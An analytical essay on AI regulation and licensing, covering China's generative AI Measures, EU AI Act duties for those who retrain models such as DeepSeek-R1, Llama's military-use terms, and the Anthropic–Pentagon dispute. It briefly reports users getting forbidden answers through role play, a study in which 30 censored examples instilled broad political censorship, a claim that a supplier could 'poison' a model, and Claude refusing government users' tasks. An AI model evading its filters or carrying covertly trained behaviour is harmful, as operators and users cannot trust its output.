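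Article 4 of the Measures requires services to uphold core socialist values. It forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, damages the country's image, or encourages separatism. It also forbids much that other countries restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity, and it calls for steps to prevent discrimination. The political terms are so broad that a company can't easily tell in advance which answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen would damage the country's image, which gives it a reason to block those subjects entirely.

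The duty falls on the provider, which the Measures define as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer services, including through a programming interface. Article 9 gives the provider the responsibility of a producer of online content. The Measures don't apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China.

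This allocation reflects the state's aim of controlling the material that reaches the public, which is how it already regulated websites and apps. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the censorship of Chinese models to these older rules, including the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and 2020 rules on online content. The operator of a service is also the easiest party to hold to such a duty, because it can filter answers and receives the complaints. The authorities can also shut a service down, whereas they can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

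Suppose a company in Shanghai opens a public chatbot that runs on R1 1776. The company is the provider, so it is responsible for what the chatbot says about Tiananmen. Perplexity is not the provider, although its retraining made those answers possible. The company could comply by putting a strict filter in front of the model. If only its own engineers used the model, the Measures would not apply.

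If the Shanghai company chose Huawei's version and users got forbidden answers through role play, as Huawei's own test suggests they often could, the company would still be responsible, not Huawei. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. A rule about services can lead to changes in a model's weights, because a provider whose filter keeps failing has to retrain its model or find another one.

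Microsoft assigns responsibility similarly. In the model card for MAI-DS-R1, it warns that the model may produce politically sensitive content that conflicts with local law, and it leaves compliance to operators.

### What EU law requires of model providers

The AI Act has no list of forbidden political opinions. Its rules for general-purpose models mainly concern documentation, copyright and large-scale risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the duties, which come mostly from Article 53. A model provider must:

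- keep technical documentation on the model's design, training and testing, for the authorities to request
- give integrators the information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source releases are exempt from some of these duties.

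Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission uses a lower figure, 10²³, as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose.

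A provider could meet every duty in Article 53 and still supply a model that repeats the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. However, an integrator could argue that Article 53 required the provider to disclose the behaviour, because routinely evading whole subjects is a limitation of the model.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act allows for someone who changes a model to become the provider of a new one, but doesn't specify how large the change must be. The European Commission (2025) proposed in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

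A modifier that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of one of the Act's general thresholds instead. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², for other general-purpose models.

The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat small and large models equally. Training on a given amount of text takes more computation when the model is larger. A single fixed limit would therefore cover someone who trained a large model on a modest data set, but miss someone who trained a small model on far more text.

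These rules apply only when someone other than the original developer changes the model. If DeepSeek itself retrained R1 to discuss Tiananmen, the result would legally be the same model, as the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), explains. DeepSeek would remain its provider. When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, the Commission suggests deciding which of them made the change by looking at who controls the weights.

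A modifier that becomes a provider has limited duties. Its documentation needs to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary only the data it added. If Perplexity became a provider, it would have to describe its 40,000 prompts but not the trillions of words DeepSeek used. The limit is less clear for models with systemic risk. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. The Commission doesn't explain how anyone could evaluate the risks of a modification without evaluating the whole model.

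### The calculation for R1

A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at six operations per parameter (each number in the weights) per token (a word or piece of a word). Two are for processing the token and four are for working out how to adjust the parameter. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the smaller number counts. DeepSeek reported training V3, on which it built R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

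6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That makes R1 a general-purpose model under the Commission's guide, but leaves it below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A third of the estimate is about 1.1 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek's additional training for R1 would raise both figures somewhat.

Assuming that each prompt and its answer average 2,500 tokens together, and that training makes a single pass through the data, Perplexity's 40,000 prompts would come to 100 million tokens and Microsoft's 460,000 examples would come to 1.15 billion.

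| Training | Estimated operations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original pre-training | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 times the threshold |
| One-third threshold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | – |
| 1.15 billion tokens | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | About 4,300 times less |
| 100 million tokens | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | About 50,000 times less |

The gaps are so large that errors in the assumptions hardly matter. Five passes through the data would still leave the smaller job about 10,000 times below the threshold. A modifier would need nearly 5 trillion tokens to reach it in one pass, or more than 10 million for each of Microsoft's examples. Even the lower fallback limit of 3.3 × 10²² is 1,500 times the compute used in the smaller job and about 130 times that used in the larger one.

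Huawei's total is harder to estimate. Reuters reports that the company used 1,000 of its Ascend chips, but not for how long. If each chip completed 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the 1,000 chips would need about four months of continuous work to reach the threshold. Retraining a finished model for that long is possible but would be unusual.

By this measure, Perplexity and Microsoft reversed R1's political behaviour without becoming providers of a new model. The Commission calls the threshold only indicative, so they could still count as providers if they significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But both companies report that R1's general abilities stayed about the same. That claim makes their models attractive to customers, and it also helps the companies argue that they made no significant change under EU rules.

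### Who documents a small change

If the modifier isn't a provider, it is unclear who has to describe the changes. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle this, even though fine-tuning on new data can give a model different biases and risks. The firm infers that the original provider remains responsible for small changes, including ones it had no part in.

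For R1, that would mean DeepSeek had to document what Perplexity and Microsoft did to its model. The Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider anything. Orrick recommends that providers use contracts to demand reports, audit rights and compensation for fines, but DeepSeek had no such contract with everyone who downloaded R1. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists 285 fine-tuned versions of R1 and 11 more based on R1 1776.

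Orrick suggests one exception, that someone who markets a modified model under their own name or trademark may become its provider even after a small change. Perplexity, Microsoft and Huawei all renamed their versions, so the exception could apply to all three. However, it is based on the Commission's general guide to product law, while the Commission's guidelines on AI models say that a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant. A company relying on the AI guidelines would have the better argument.

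Orrick finds nothing in the guidelines on whether someone who modifies a model repeatedly must add the changes together. It is also unclear what happens when different people modify a model in turn, each using very little computation. The last version might behave very differently from R1 without any of them having become a provider.

An integrator that builds a product on any of these versions can still be the provider of an AI system, with separate duties, but it may have to find out for itself what the modifiers changed.

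In December 2025, Microsoft (2025) voluntarily published a data summary for MAI-DS-R1 in which it calls itself the model's developer. The summary gives the number of examples and their general purpose, but not which political topics they covered or which answers Microsoft considered correct. It also states that the training data contains no text and lists all 460,000 examples under "other". The summary would do little to help an integrator predict how the model will answer questions about Taiwan.

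### Whether computation is the right measure

The best argument for the threshold is that a company can estimate how much computation a job will take and know before it starts whether it will become a provider. Under a test based on behaviour, the company would have to train the model, compare it with the original on thousands of questions and decide which differences mattered. Large developers could afford that more easily than a small firm that only wants a model to write in its house style. The Commission presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden.

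A behavioural test would also be awkward to apply to politics. Officials would have to decide whether a changed answer about Taiwan was significant, and companies could suspect them of objecting to its political content. The US government's neutrality rule for the models it buys has already raised that suspicion.

However, the amount of computation is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour will change. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Alibaba model on 1,000 ordinary training examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests were largely unaffected. The censorship also spread to political subjects that the 30 answers had not covered, so people who make a small change may not know its full effect.

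The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to be significant, which is plausible, but it doesn't follow that one below the threshold is minor. The Commission also justifies extra duties for large modifications to the riskiest models by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee their effects, but the effects of a small modification by a stranger can be just as hard to foresee.

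The threshold fits some duties better than others. Someone who uses a third of the original computation has probably added a lot of data, so a copyright policy and a training summary are useful. Those duties would achieve less for a modifier with 40,000 prompts. Integrators need a short account from that modifier of which behaviours it tried to change, how it tested them and what got worse. A duty to publish this account with any modified weights wouldn't require a computation threshold, and would take little work because the modifier already has the information. The Commission accepts that its approach may have to change as technology and the market evolve, but it gives rising computation as the likely reason, and more computation would not bring cases like R1 1776 within the rule.

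*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers how to regulate developers who modify existing models. Modifiers can add dangerous capabilities or remove safety features, which weakens any rule that applies only to the original developer. But modifiers are numerous and varied, so regulating them all directly would be difficult and could hold back innovation. According to the paper, lawmakers will probably need to make original developers reduce the risks of later modification, for example by restricting what others can change. The paper also considers softer tools, such as voluntary guidance and clearer liability law, and supports regulating modifiers directly where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

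The paper's main proposal works best for hosted models, whose developers can refuse a fine-tuning job. DeepSeek could have limited modification of R1 only before publishing it, by making unwanted changes harder, but that would have protected the political censorship as well as the safety training.

Rules that apply directly to those who modify models would need to distinguish refusals to answer political questions from refusals to produce harmful material. Microsoft's version of R1 answers more political questions than the original and produces less harmful material. A regulator that counted only how often a retrained model refused could therefore mistake an improvement in safety for a loss, or a loss for an improvement.

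## Llama's licence and the American and Chinese militaries

A developer that has published a model's weights can't close a user's account, so its licence is the main way it can still try to control how people use the model. Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models prohibited military use. In November 2024, Meta called the Chinese army's use of Llama unauthorised, and three days later it opened Llama to American defence agencies. Both could run the same weights, but only the American agencies had Meta's permission.

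### ChatBIT and Meta's exception

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence. They had built it by fine-tuning an early Llama model for military questions and dialogue, using 100,000 records. In the Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) wrote that two of the researchers' three institutions came under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army. The researchers planned to explore strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions next.

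ChatBIT may not have been very useful. The researchers reported that it beat some models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they measured this or say whether it had entered service. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" and questioned whether they had added any capability. But a small set of examples can redirect abilities a model already has, as the retraining of DeepSeek-R1 showed.

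Two other Chinese researchers, at the state aircraft maker AVIC, described using Llama 2 to train jamming strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Another Chinese paper described a Llama system for the police.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of Llama by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A longer version of the report, the Ghanaian Times' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, also includes a Meta spokesperson's statement that the alleged role of one outdated American model is "irrelevant" compared with China's own spending on AI. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because the ban does little for security if it hardly matters whether the Chinese army uses Llama.

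The Reuters report appeared on 1 November 2024. On 4 November, the day before the US presidential election, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced that Llama was available to US national security agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents. Scale AI was fine-tuning it for national security missions such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities.

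Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes* calls this an exception to the acceptable use policy. NDTV reports that a spokesperson confirmed it also covered the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. MediaPost's *Meta Makes Its AI Models Available To US Military, Government Allies* describes a later extension to allies in Europe and Asia. Clegg's announcement doesn't mention ChatBIT. Meta is unlikely to have arranged 14 partnerships over a weekend, so the Reuters report may have affected the timing more than the decision.

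Scale AI's project and the Chinese researchers' plans both involved fine-tuning Llama to help officers plan operations. Meta distinguished between them by who the user was. Clegg argued that American open models should become the world's standard ahead of China's, and that countries using AI for national security were responsible for using it ethically and lawfully. This position makes states responsible for how their militaries use Llama, while Meta decides which states' militaries may use it.

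An American contractor that builds on Llama also takes a risk that no licence can remove, because a hostile army can download the weights the contractor started from and search them for weaknesses. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that commercial models give adversaries more ways to attack military systems, and that armed forces may need to keep their AI separate from such models. The paper adds that keeping weights secret would not solve the problem, because attackers can extract training data and some of a model's parameters from its answers alone.

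### The Llama 4 terms, clause by clause

In August 2026, Meta still offered its Llama models under a community licence and an acceptable use policy. An edit to the Llama 3 licence that month changed only web addresses, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). The terms for Llama 4 date from 5 April 2025.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) gives users a free, worldwide right to use, copy, change and redistribute the model. People accept the terms by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of Llama 4. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse.

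The licence incorporates Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). Users promise not to use Llama 4, "or allow others to use" it, for a long list of purposes, including crime, harassment, discrimination in employment, unlicensed professional practice, malware, disinformation and spam. They must not get around Llama 4's safety measures or hide known dangers from the people who use their products. The list also includes operating heavy machinery, so the port operator's panic alarm for crane drivers, which the EU's AI Act allows as a safety measure, might break Meta's rules if it ran on Llama 4.

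The wording of the military ban and Meta's conduct both suggest that it covers more than dangerous military work. The ban comes under a heading about activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm", so a contractor could argue that Oracle is free to summarise maintenance documents. But the heading introduces its list with "including use of Llama 4 related to the following", and the first item is simply "Military, warfare". Meta also presented even the maintenance work as part of its new permission for defence agencies, which suggests that the work needed permission.

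Meta wrote this policy five months after Clegg's announcement, but it contains no exception for the US or its allies. Agencies and partner companies may have separate agreements with Meta. A small defence firm without one would have to rely on a blog post that contradicts the licence. If Meta objected, the firm could argue that Meta had publicly waived the ban, but written permission would be safer.

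The policy also restricts some users according to where they are based. For models that handle images as well as text, Meta grants no licence to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. They may still use finished products that contain such models. A French software firm therefore can't build on these models as its American competitor can, but it can buy the competitor's product.

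Anyone who redistributes Llama 4 has to include the licence and a copyright notice and display the words "Built with Llama". If they use Llama or its outputs to train another model and distribute it, they must also put "Llama" at the start of its name, so distributing a model called ChatBIT would break the current terms. A person who visits a website built on Llama never receives the weights, and the integrator doesn't have to show them the licence. But the integrator has promised not to allow forbidden uses, so it would be wise to put similar rules in its own terms of service.

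Under the licence, Meta supplies Llama 4 "as is" and makes users solely responsible for deciding whether it suits their purpose. Meta also excludes liability for lost profits and indirect damage. The licence does not expressly exclude direct losses, but a user who paid nothing and received no warranty would struggle to show that Meta had broken a promise.

Llama's users must indemnify Meta against any outside claim related to their use or distribution of the model, under the last sentence of a clause about intellectual property. This duty applies even if they have followed every term of the licence. If a patient sued Meta over a medical product built on Llama, for example, the product's maker might have to pay Meta's costs. The patient's rights depend on the general law of liability.

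Meta may terminate the licence for any breach, and the user must then delete Llama, but Meta cannot check whether someone has deleted a file from a private computer. The licence lists the provisions that survive termination, and the user's duty to indemnify Meta is not among them. A user who lost the licence for breaking the rules could therefore argue that they no longer had to protect Meta from new claims, although a court might hold that the duty continues for anything done before termination.

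### Licences without a list of forbidden uses

Many developers publish weights under general software licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, that do not restrict use. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta did so in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the new licence as an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". Meta also promised to publish the weights of a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

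The table compares these terms. Its Gemma row uses Google's 2024 terms, which the legal scholars Henderson and Lemley quote in part.

| Model and licence | Limits on use | Who carries responsibility for use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta's own licence) | Long list, including military use; separate licence for the largest companies | The user, who must also cover outside claims against Meta |
| Muse Glimmer (Apache 2.0) | None in the licence | The user; Meta disclaims warranties and, as far as the law allows, liability |
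| gpt-oss-safeguard (Apache 2.0) | None in the licence | The user; OpenAI makes the same disclaimers |
| DeepSeek-R1 (MIT) | None in the licence | The user; DeepSeek disclaims warranties and liability |
| Gemma (Google's 2024 terms) | Google's list of prohibited uses | The user and the user's customers, who are "solely responsible" for outputs and what follows from them |

All five licences leave users responsible for how they use the model. They differ mainly in whether the developer also tries to restrict what the model is used for. If the Chinese army's researchers built a new ChatBIT on Muse Glimmer, the Apache licence would not prohibit its military use. Any objection would have to rest on something else, such as export controls.

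Meta presented the Muse Glimmer release as part of the competition with China, as Clegg had done with the military exception. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calling for the removal of hurdles that make it harder for American open models to compete. A use policy that foreign rivals don't impose could be one such hurdle, because customers may prefer a model with fewer conditions.

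### Whether Meta owns anything it can license

A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Ordinary open-source licences work because programmers own the copyright in their code, so they can sue anyone who copies it without following the conditions, including people who never agreed to them. Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that AI developers may have no property right in their models' weights, in which case nobody needs the developers' permission to use a copy.

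Henderson and Lemley give two main reasons why US copyright law probably doesn't protect a model's weights. First, copyright requires a human author, and although people choose the training data and methods, an automated process sets the billions of numbers. The US Copyright Office has refused to register images that people generated from prompts, because the users did not control how the system carried out their instructions. Second, copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

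Weights differ from compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers and which courts do protect. A compiler translates a program that a person wrote, but nobody wrote an earlier, human-readable version of the weights. The distinction is reasonable, though a developer could reply that its weights reflect thousands of human decisions about data and training.

A developer might instead claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. US law protects a compilation only if someone selected or arranged the material creatively, and developers mostly collect and filter data automatically. A developer that claimed its weights stored the data would also help the authors who are suing AI companies on the ground that models contain copies of their books. Copyright probably protects the short program that runs the weights, but users can easily switch to another.

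### The reply from contract law

Meta could still sue for breach of contract, since contracts can restrict the use of things that nobody owns. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit enforced packaged terms that banned commercial use of a database. It reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who accept it. Most US courts treat a click as acceptance, and many treat a conspicuous link to the terms as enough. On this approach, Meta would have a good claim against an integrator who clicked "I Accept" and then built software for weapons.

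Other courts are less willing to enforce such terms. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including breach of contract, when they amount to copyright claims under another name. In 2022, the Second Circuit rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius, which accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. Genius didn't own the songs.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that X could not use its terms to stop a company from collecting and selling public posts. He held that X was trying to create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had enacted. The decision is especially relevant to Llama because Meta's licence sends all disputes to California's courts. Alsup distinguished standard terms imposed on millions of people, which were his concern, from a contract negotiated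 by two sophisticated parties. Meta would therefore have a stronger case against a defence contractor with a signed agreement than against a stranger who downloaded the model.

Henderson and Lemley think that courts are most likely to reject terms that forbid using a model to build a competing one, because these resemble control over copying. Terms against harmful uses, including military use, are more likely to be enforced because they serve other purposes, such as privacy or public safety.

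Even a valid contract binds only the parties who agreed to it. People often upload copies of open models to other sites, sometimes without the original terms. Meta's licence treats use as acceptance, but someone who never saw the terms has a strong argument that they didn't agree to them.

To enforce Llama's licence over ChatBIT, Meta would first have to show where the researchers got the model and which terms they had accepted. It would then have to persuade a court to act against institutes of the Chinese army, and prove a loss that money could compensate. Montgomery may be right that the use was unauthorised under the policy, but that doesn't give Meta a practical remedy.

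### Enforcement so far

Henderson and Lemley wrote in late 2024 that they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use. Meta had come closest with the first Llama model. In March 2023, it sent copyright takedown notices to have unofficial copies removed from the software site GitHub. It gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

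Companies that host their models have found it easier to enforce their terms. OpenAI banned a developer who had used its technology to make a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate. It could do this without going to court because it controlled the developer's account. Hosts can also negotiate limits with customers, including military ones.

Public authorities have acted against harmful uses of open models without relying on licences. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued companies behind websites that used modified open image models to make sexual images of people without their consent. He sued under California's law against unlawful business practices. Henderson and Lemley prefer this approach because elected legislatures decide which uses to forbid, while a company can write its terms to suit itself and ignore breaches that don't affect its business.

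### The case for responsible-use licences

Supporters of these licences want to make them clearer and more consistent. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) examined 77 clauses from seven licences, including Llama 2's. Nearly all of the restrictions simply prohibited a use, and almost all of the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. The paper advocates standard clauses that developers can adapt using software tools. Such clauses would help integrators that combine several models, and might persuade a court that users knew what they were accepting. They would not create a property right or bind anyone who had not accepted the licence.

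A better defence is that the terms influence people even if no court enforces them. Henderson and Lemley accept that companies may comply to avoid an expensive lawsuit, and cite research showing that people feel bound by unenforceable contracts. Before Meta allowed military use of Llama, Lockheed Martin's lawyers would probably have objected to using it on military projects, but the Chinese army's researchers had little reason to care about the terms. The terms therefore have most effect on users who already take legal risks seriously.

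Meta's ban on getting around Llama's safety measures has no exception for researchers who do so to find and report weaknesses, which is work Meta should want to encourage. Henderson and Lemley warn that such terms discourage honest testing without stopping anyone who intends harm.

Legislatures can give licence terms more force. California's AI Transparency Act, for instance, requires developers to bind their licensees by contract to preserve a model's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the model. The lack of copyright matters less here because the Act itself imposes the duty to stop. Henderson and Lemley still expect little compliance from users of open weights, since someone has to discover the violation.

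### How the terms get lost

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, studied what happens to licences when models are used in software. They collected details of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models listed on Hugging Face by late April 2025. They then selected 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python programs that used them. After excluding programs that only mentioned a model, for example in a comment, they had 136,375 software projects that ran 6,999 models.

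They then compared each model's licence with the licence of the software that used it. The two conflicted in 35.5% of 362,424 pairs. In 84.9% of the conflicts, the model had a licence written specifically for AI, often with rules about the model's use, and the software had a permissive licence such as MIT. When a model had an AI-specific licence, the software that used it kept that type of licence in only 0.4% of cases.

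These figures depend heavily on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues counted one whenever the software's licence dropped terms that they thought an AI licence required it to pass on. For the same stage, they found a rate of 1.1% using a compatibility table from an earlier study and 3.2% using the European Commission's table. They consider both tables inadequate for AI licences.

The researchers' rule may be too strict, however. A programmer can put an MIT licence on a program that downloads Llama when it runs, without claiming that this licence covers Llama. Meta requires a copy of its agreement to accompany the weights, and such a program contains none. The 35.5% is therefore an unreliable count of broken contracts. It is better evidence of what later users see, because someone who reads only the program's licence will find no rule about military use or medical advice. The researchers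 calculated that choosing a different licence for the software would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts.

Terms also disappear when people modify models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about 2 million models on Hugging Face, found that when a modified model's licence differed from the original's, the change tended to be from a restrictive licence to a more open one. The licences that models most often started with before such a change were nearly all versions of the Llama licence, the Gemma licence or OpenRAIL, a family of licences with rules on responsible use. The study suggests that the pressure to be open outweighs developers' fear of being sued.

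Suppose a modifier fine-tunes Llama 4 and publishes the result under the MIT licence, and a software firm downloads it in good faith. If Meta owns copyright in the weights, the modifier could not grant rights it didn't have, so the firm may be infringing without knowing it. If Meta has no copyright, the firm probably owes Meta nothing, and Meta can pursue only the modifier. Losing the licence text therefore weakens Meta's control much more if Henderson and Lemley are right about ownership.

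### The price of restricting use in the EU

A developer can lose exemptions under the EU's AI Act by attaching any restrictions to its model's licence. Article 53(2) lifts two of the four main duties on model providers, the technical documentation and the information for integrators, if the developer publishes the model under a free and open-source licence. A developer outside the EU that does so also doesn't need a representative there. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

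To qualify for the exemption, the licence must allow people to use, modify and distribute the model. A developer that forbids harmful uses may therefore lose the exemption and take on more duties than one that allows everything. However, according to Orrick's summary of the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence may include specific safety terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

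The Llama 4 licence would probably not qualify. Its limit on companies with more than 700 million users protects Meta's business, and its terms for models that handle images deny rights to developers based in the EU. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, does not recognise the licence either, according to the OSAI Index of AI models' openness. A licence that banned only a few dangerous uses, such as developing biological weapons, would be more likely to qualify.

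A general ban on military use is harder to judge, because it covers both selecting targets, which plainly endangers people, and summarising repair manuals, as Oracle was doing. When a developer waives the ban for its own country's allies, the ban also looks less like a safety rule and more like a way of taking sides.

The extra duties should not trouble a company of Meta's size, which has to record much of the same information anyway to train a model. Developers of models with systemic risk lose nothing by adding restrictions, because they can't get the exemption anyway. The trade-off mainly affects small developers of less powerful models, who are also the least able to sue a user. For many of them, a permissive licence will be the sensible choice, because a ban they can't enforce hardly justifies the extra paperwork.

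If the developer of a fully open model relies on the exemption, integrators may use the model for any lawful purpose, but Article 53 gives them no right to information about the model's limitations beyond what the developer must publish.

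## Claude and the Pentagon: who sets the limits on a hosted model

Meta could not enforce Llama's military ban because it had already released the weights. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and normally serves the models itself or through cloud companies, so it can refuse a request or close an account. But the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gets a version called Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners, and Anthropic has no access to the copies on the Department's systems.

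In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over two uses of Claude that Anthropic would not allow. Two courts have since disagreed about whether a supplier that insists on such limits can be a threat to national security.

### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous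 warfare, in which the AI system itself picks a target and launches the strike.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put a similar clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

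Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later pointed out that the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a danger in the first threat and as essential to national security in the second.

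Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told every company that does business with the military to stop all commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this wider ban. The Pentagon made its formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said he thought they were "very close".

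The military kept using Claude while the two sides argued. It had used Claude in connection with various operations since 2024, according to an April court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Michael complained in his assessment that Anthropic's leaders had questioned Claude's use during active operations. He later explained that he was referring to a remark one unnamed executive made to a software vendor. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities or the operation's legality. Anthropic did nothing to stop the military from using Claude, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

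Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* also reports the military's assurance that people made the final decisions. "Advanced AI tools" could mean many products, so the phrase doesn't establish that Claude was among the tools used.

### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The older one, which Judge Lin considered, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under the 2018 Act.

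In March 2026, Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the older statute is aimed at covert attacks, so a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government and had denied the company a fair chance to respond.

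The technical evidence weakened the government's case. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change a deployed model or switch it off. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from new versions, and the government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" one. Judge Lin answered that many suppliers of military software could do the same with an update, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it.

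On 25 September, two of the three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation under the 2018 Act in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas relied heavily on limits inside the model. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In the incident the government stressed in California, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

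The majority's reading of the statute matters more than that incident. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade group critical of the ruling, explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. Under those definitions, a supplier's motives are irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction would become a risk as soon as the Pentagon called the restriction unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

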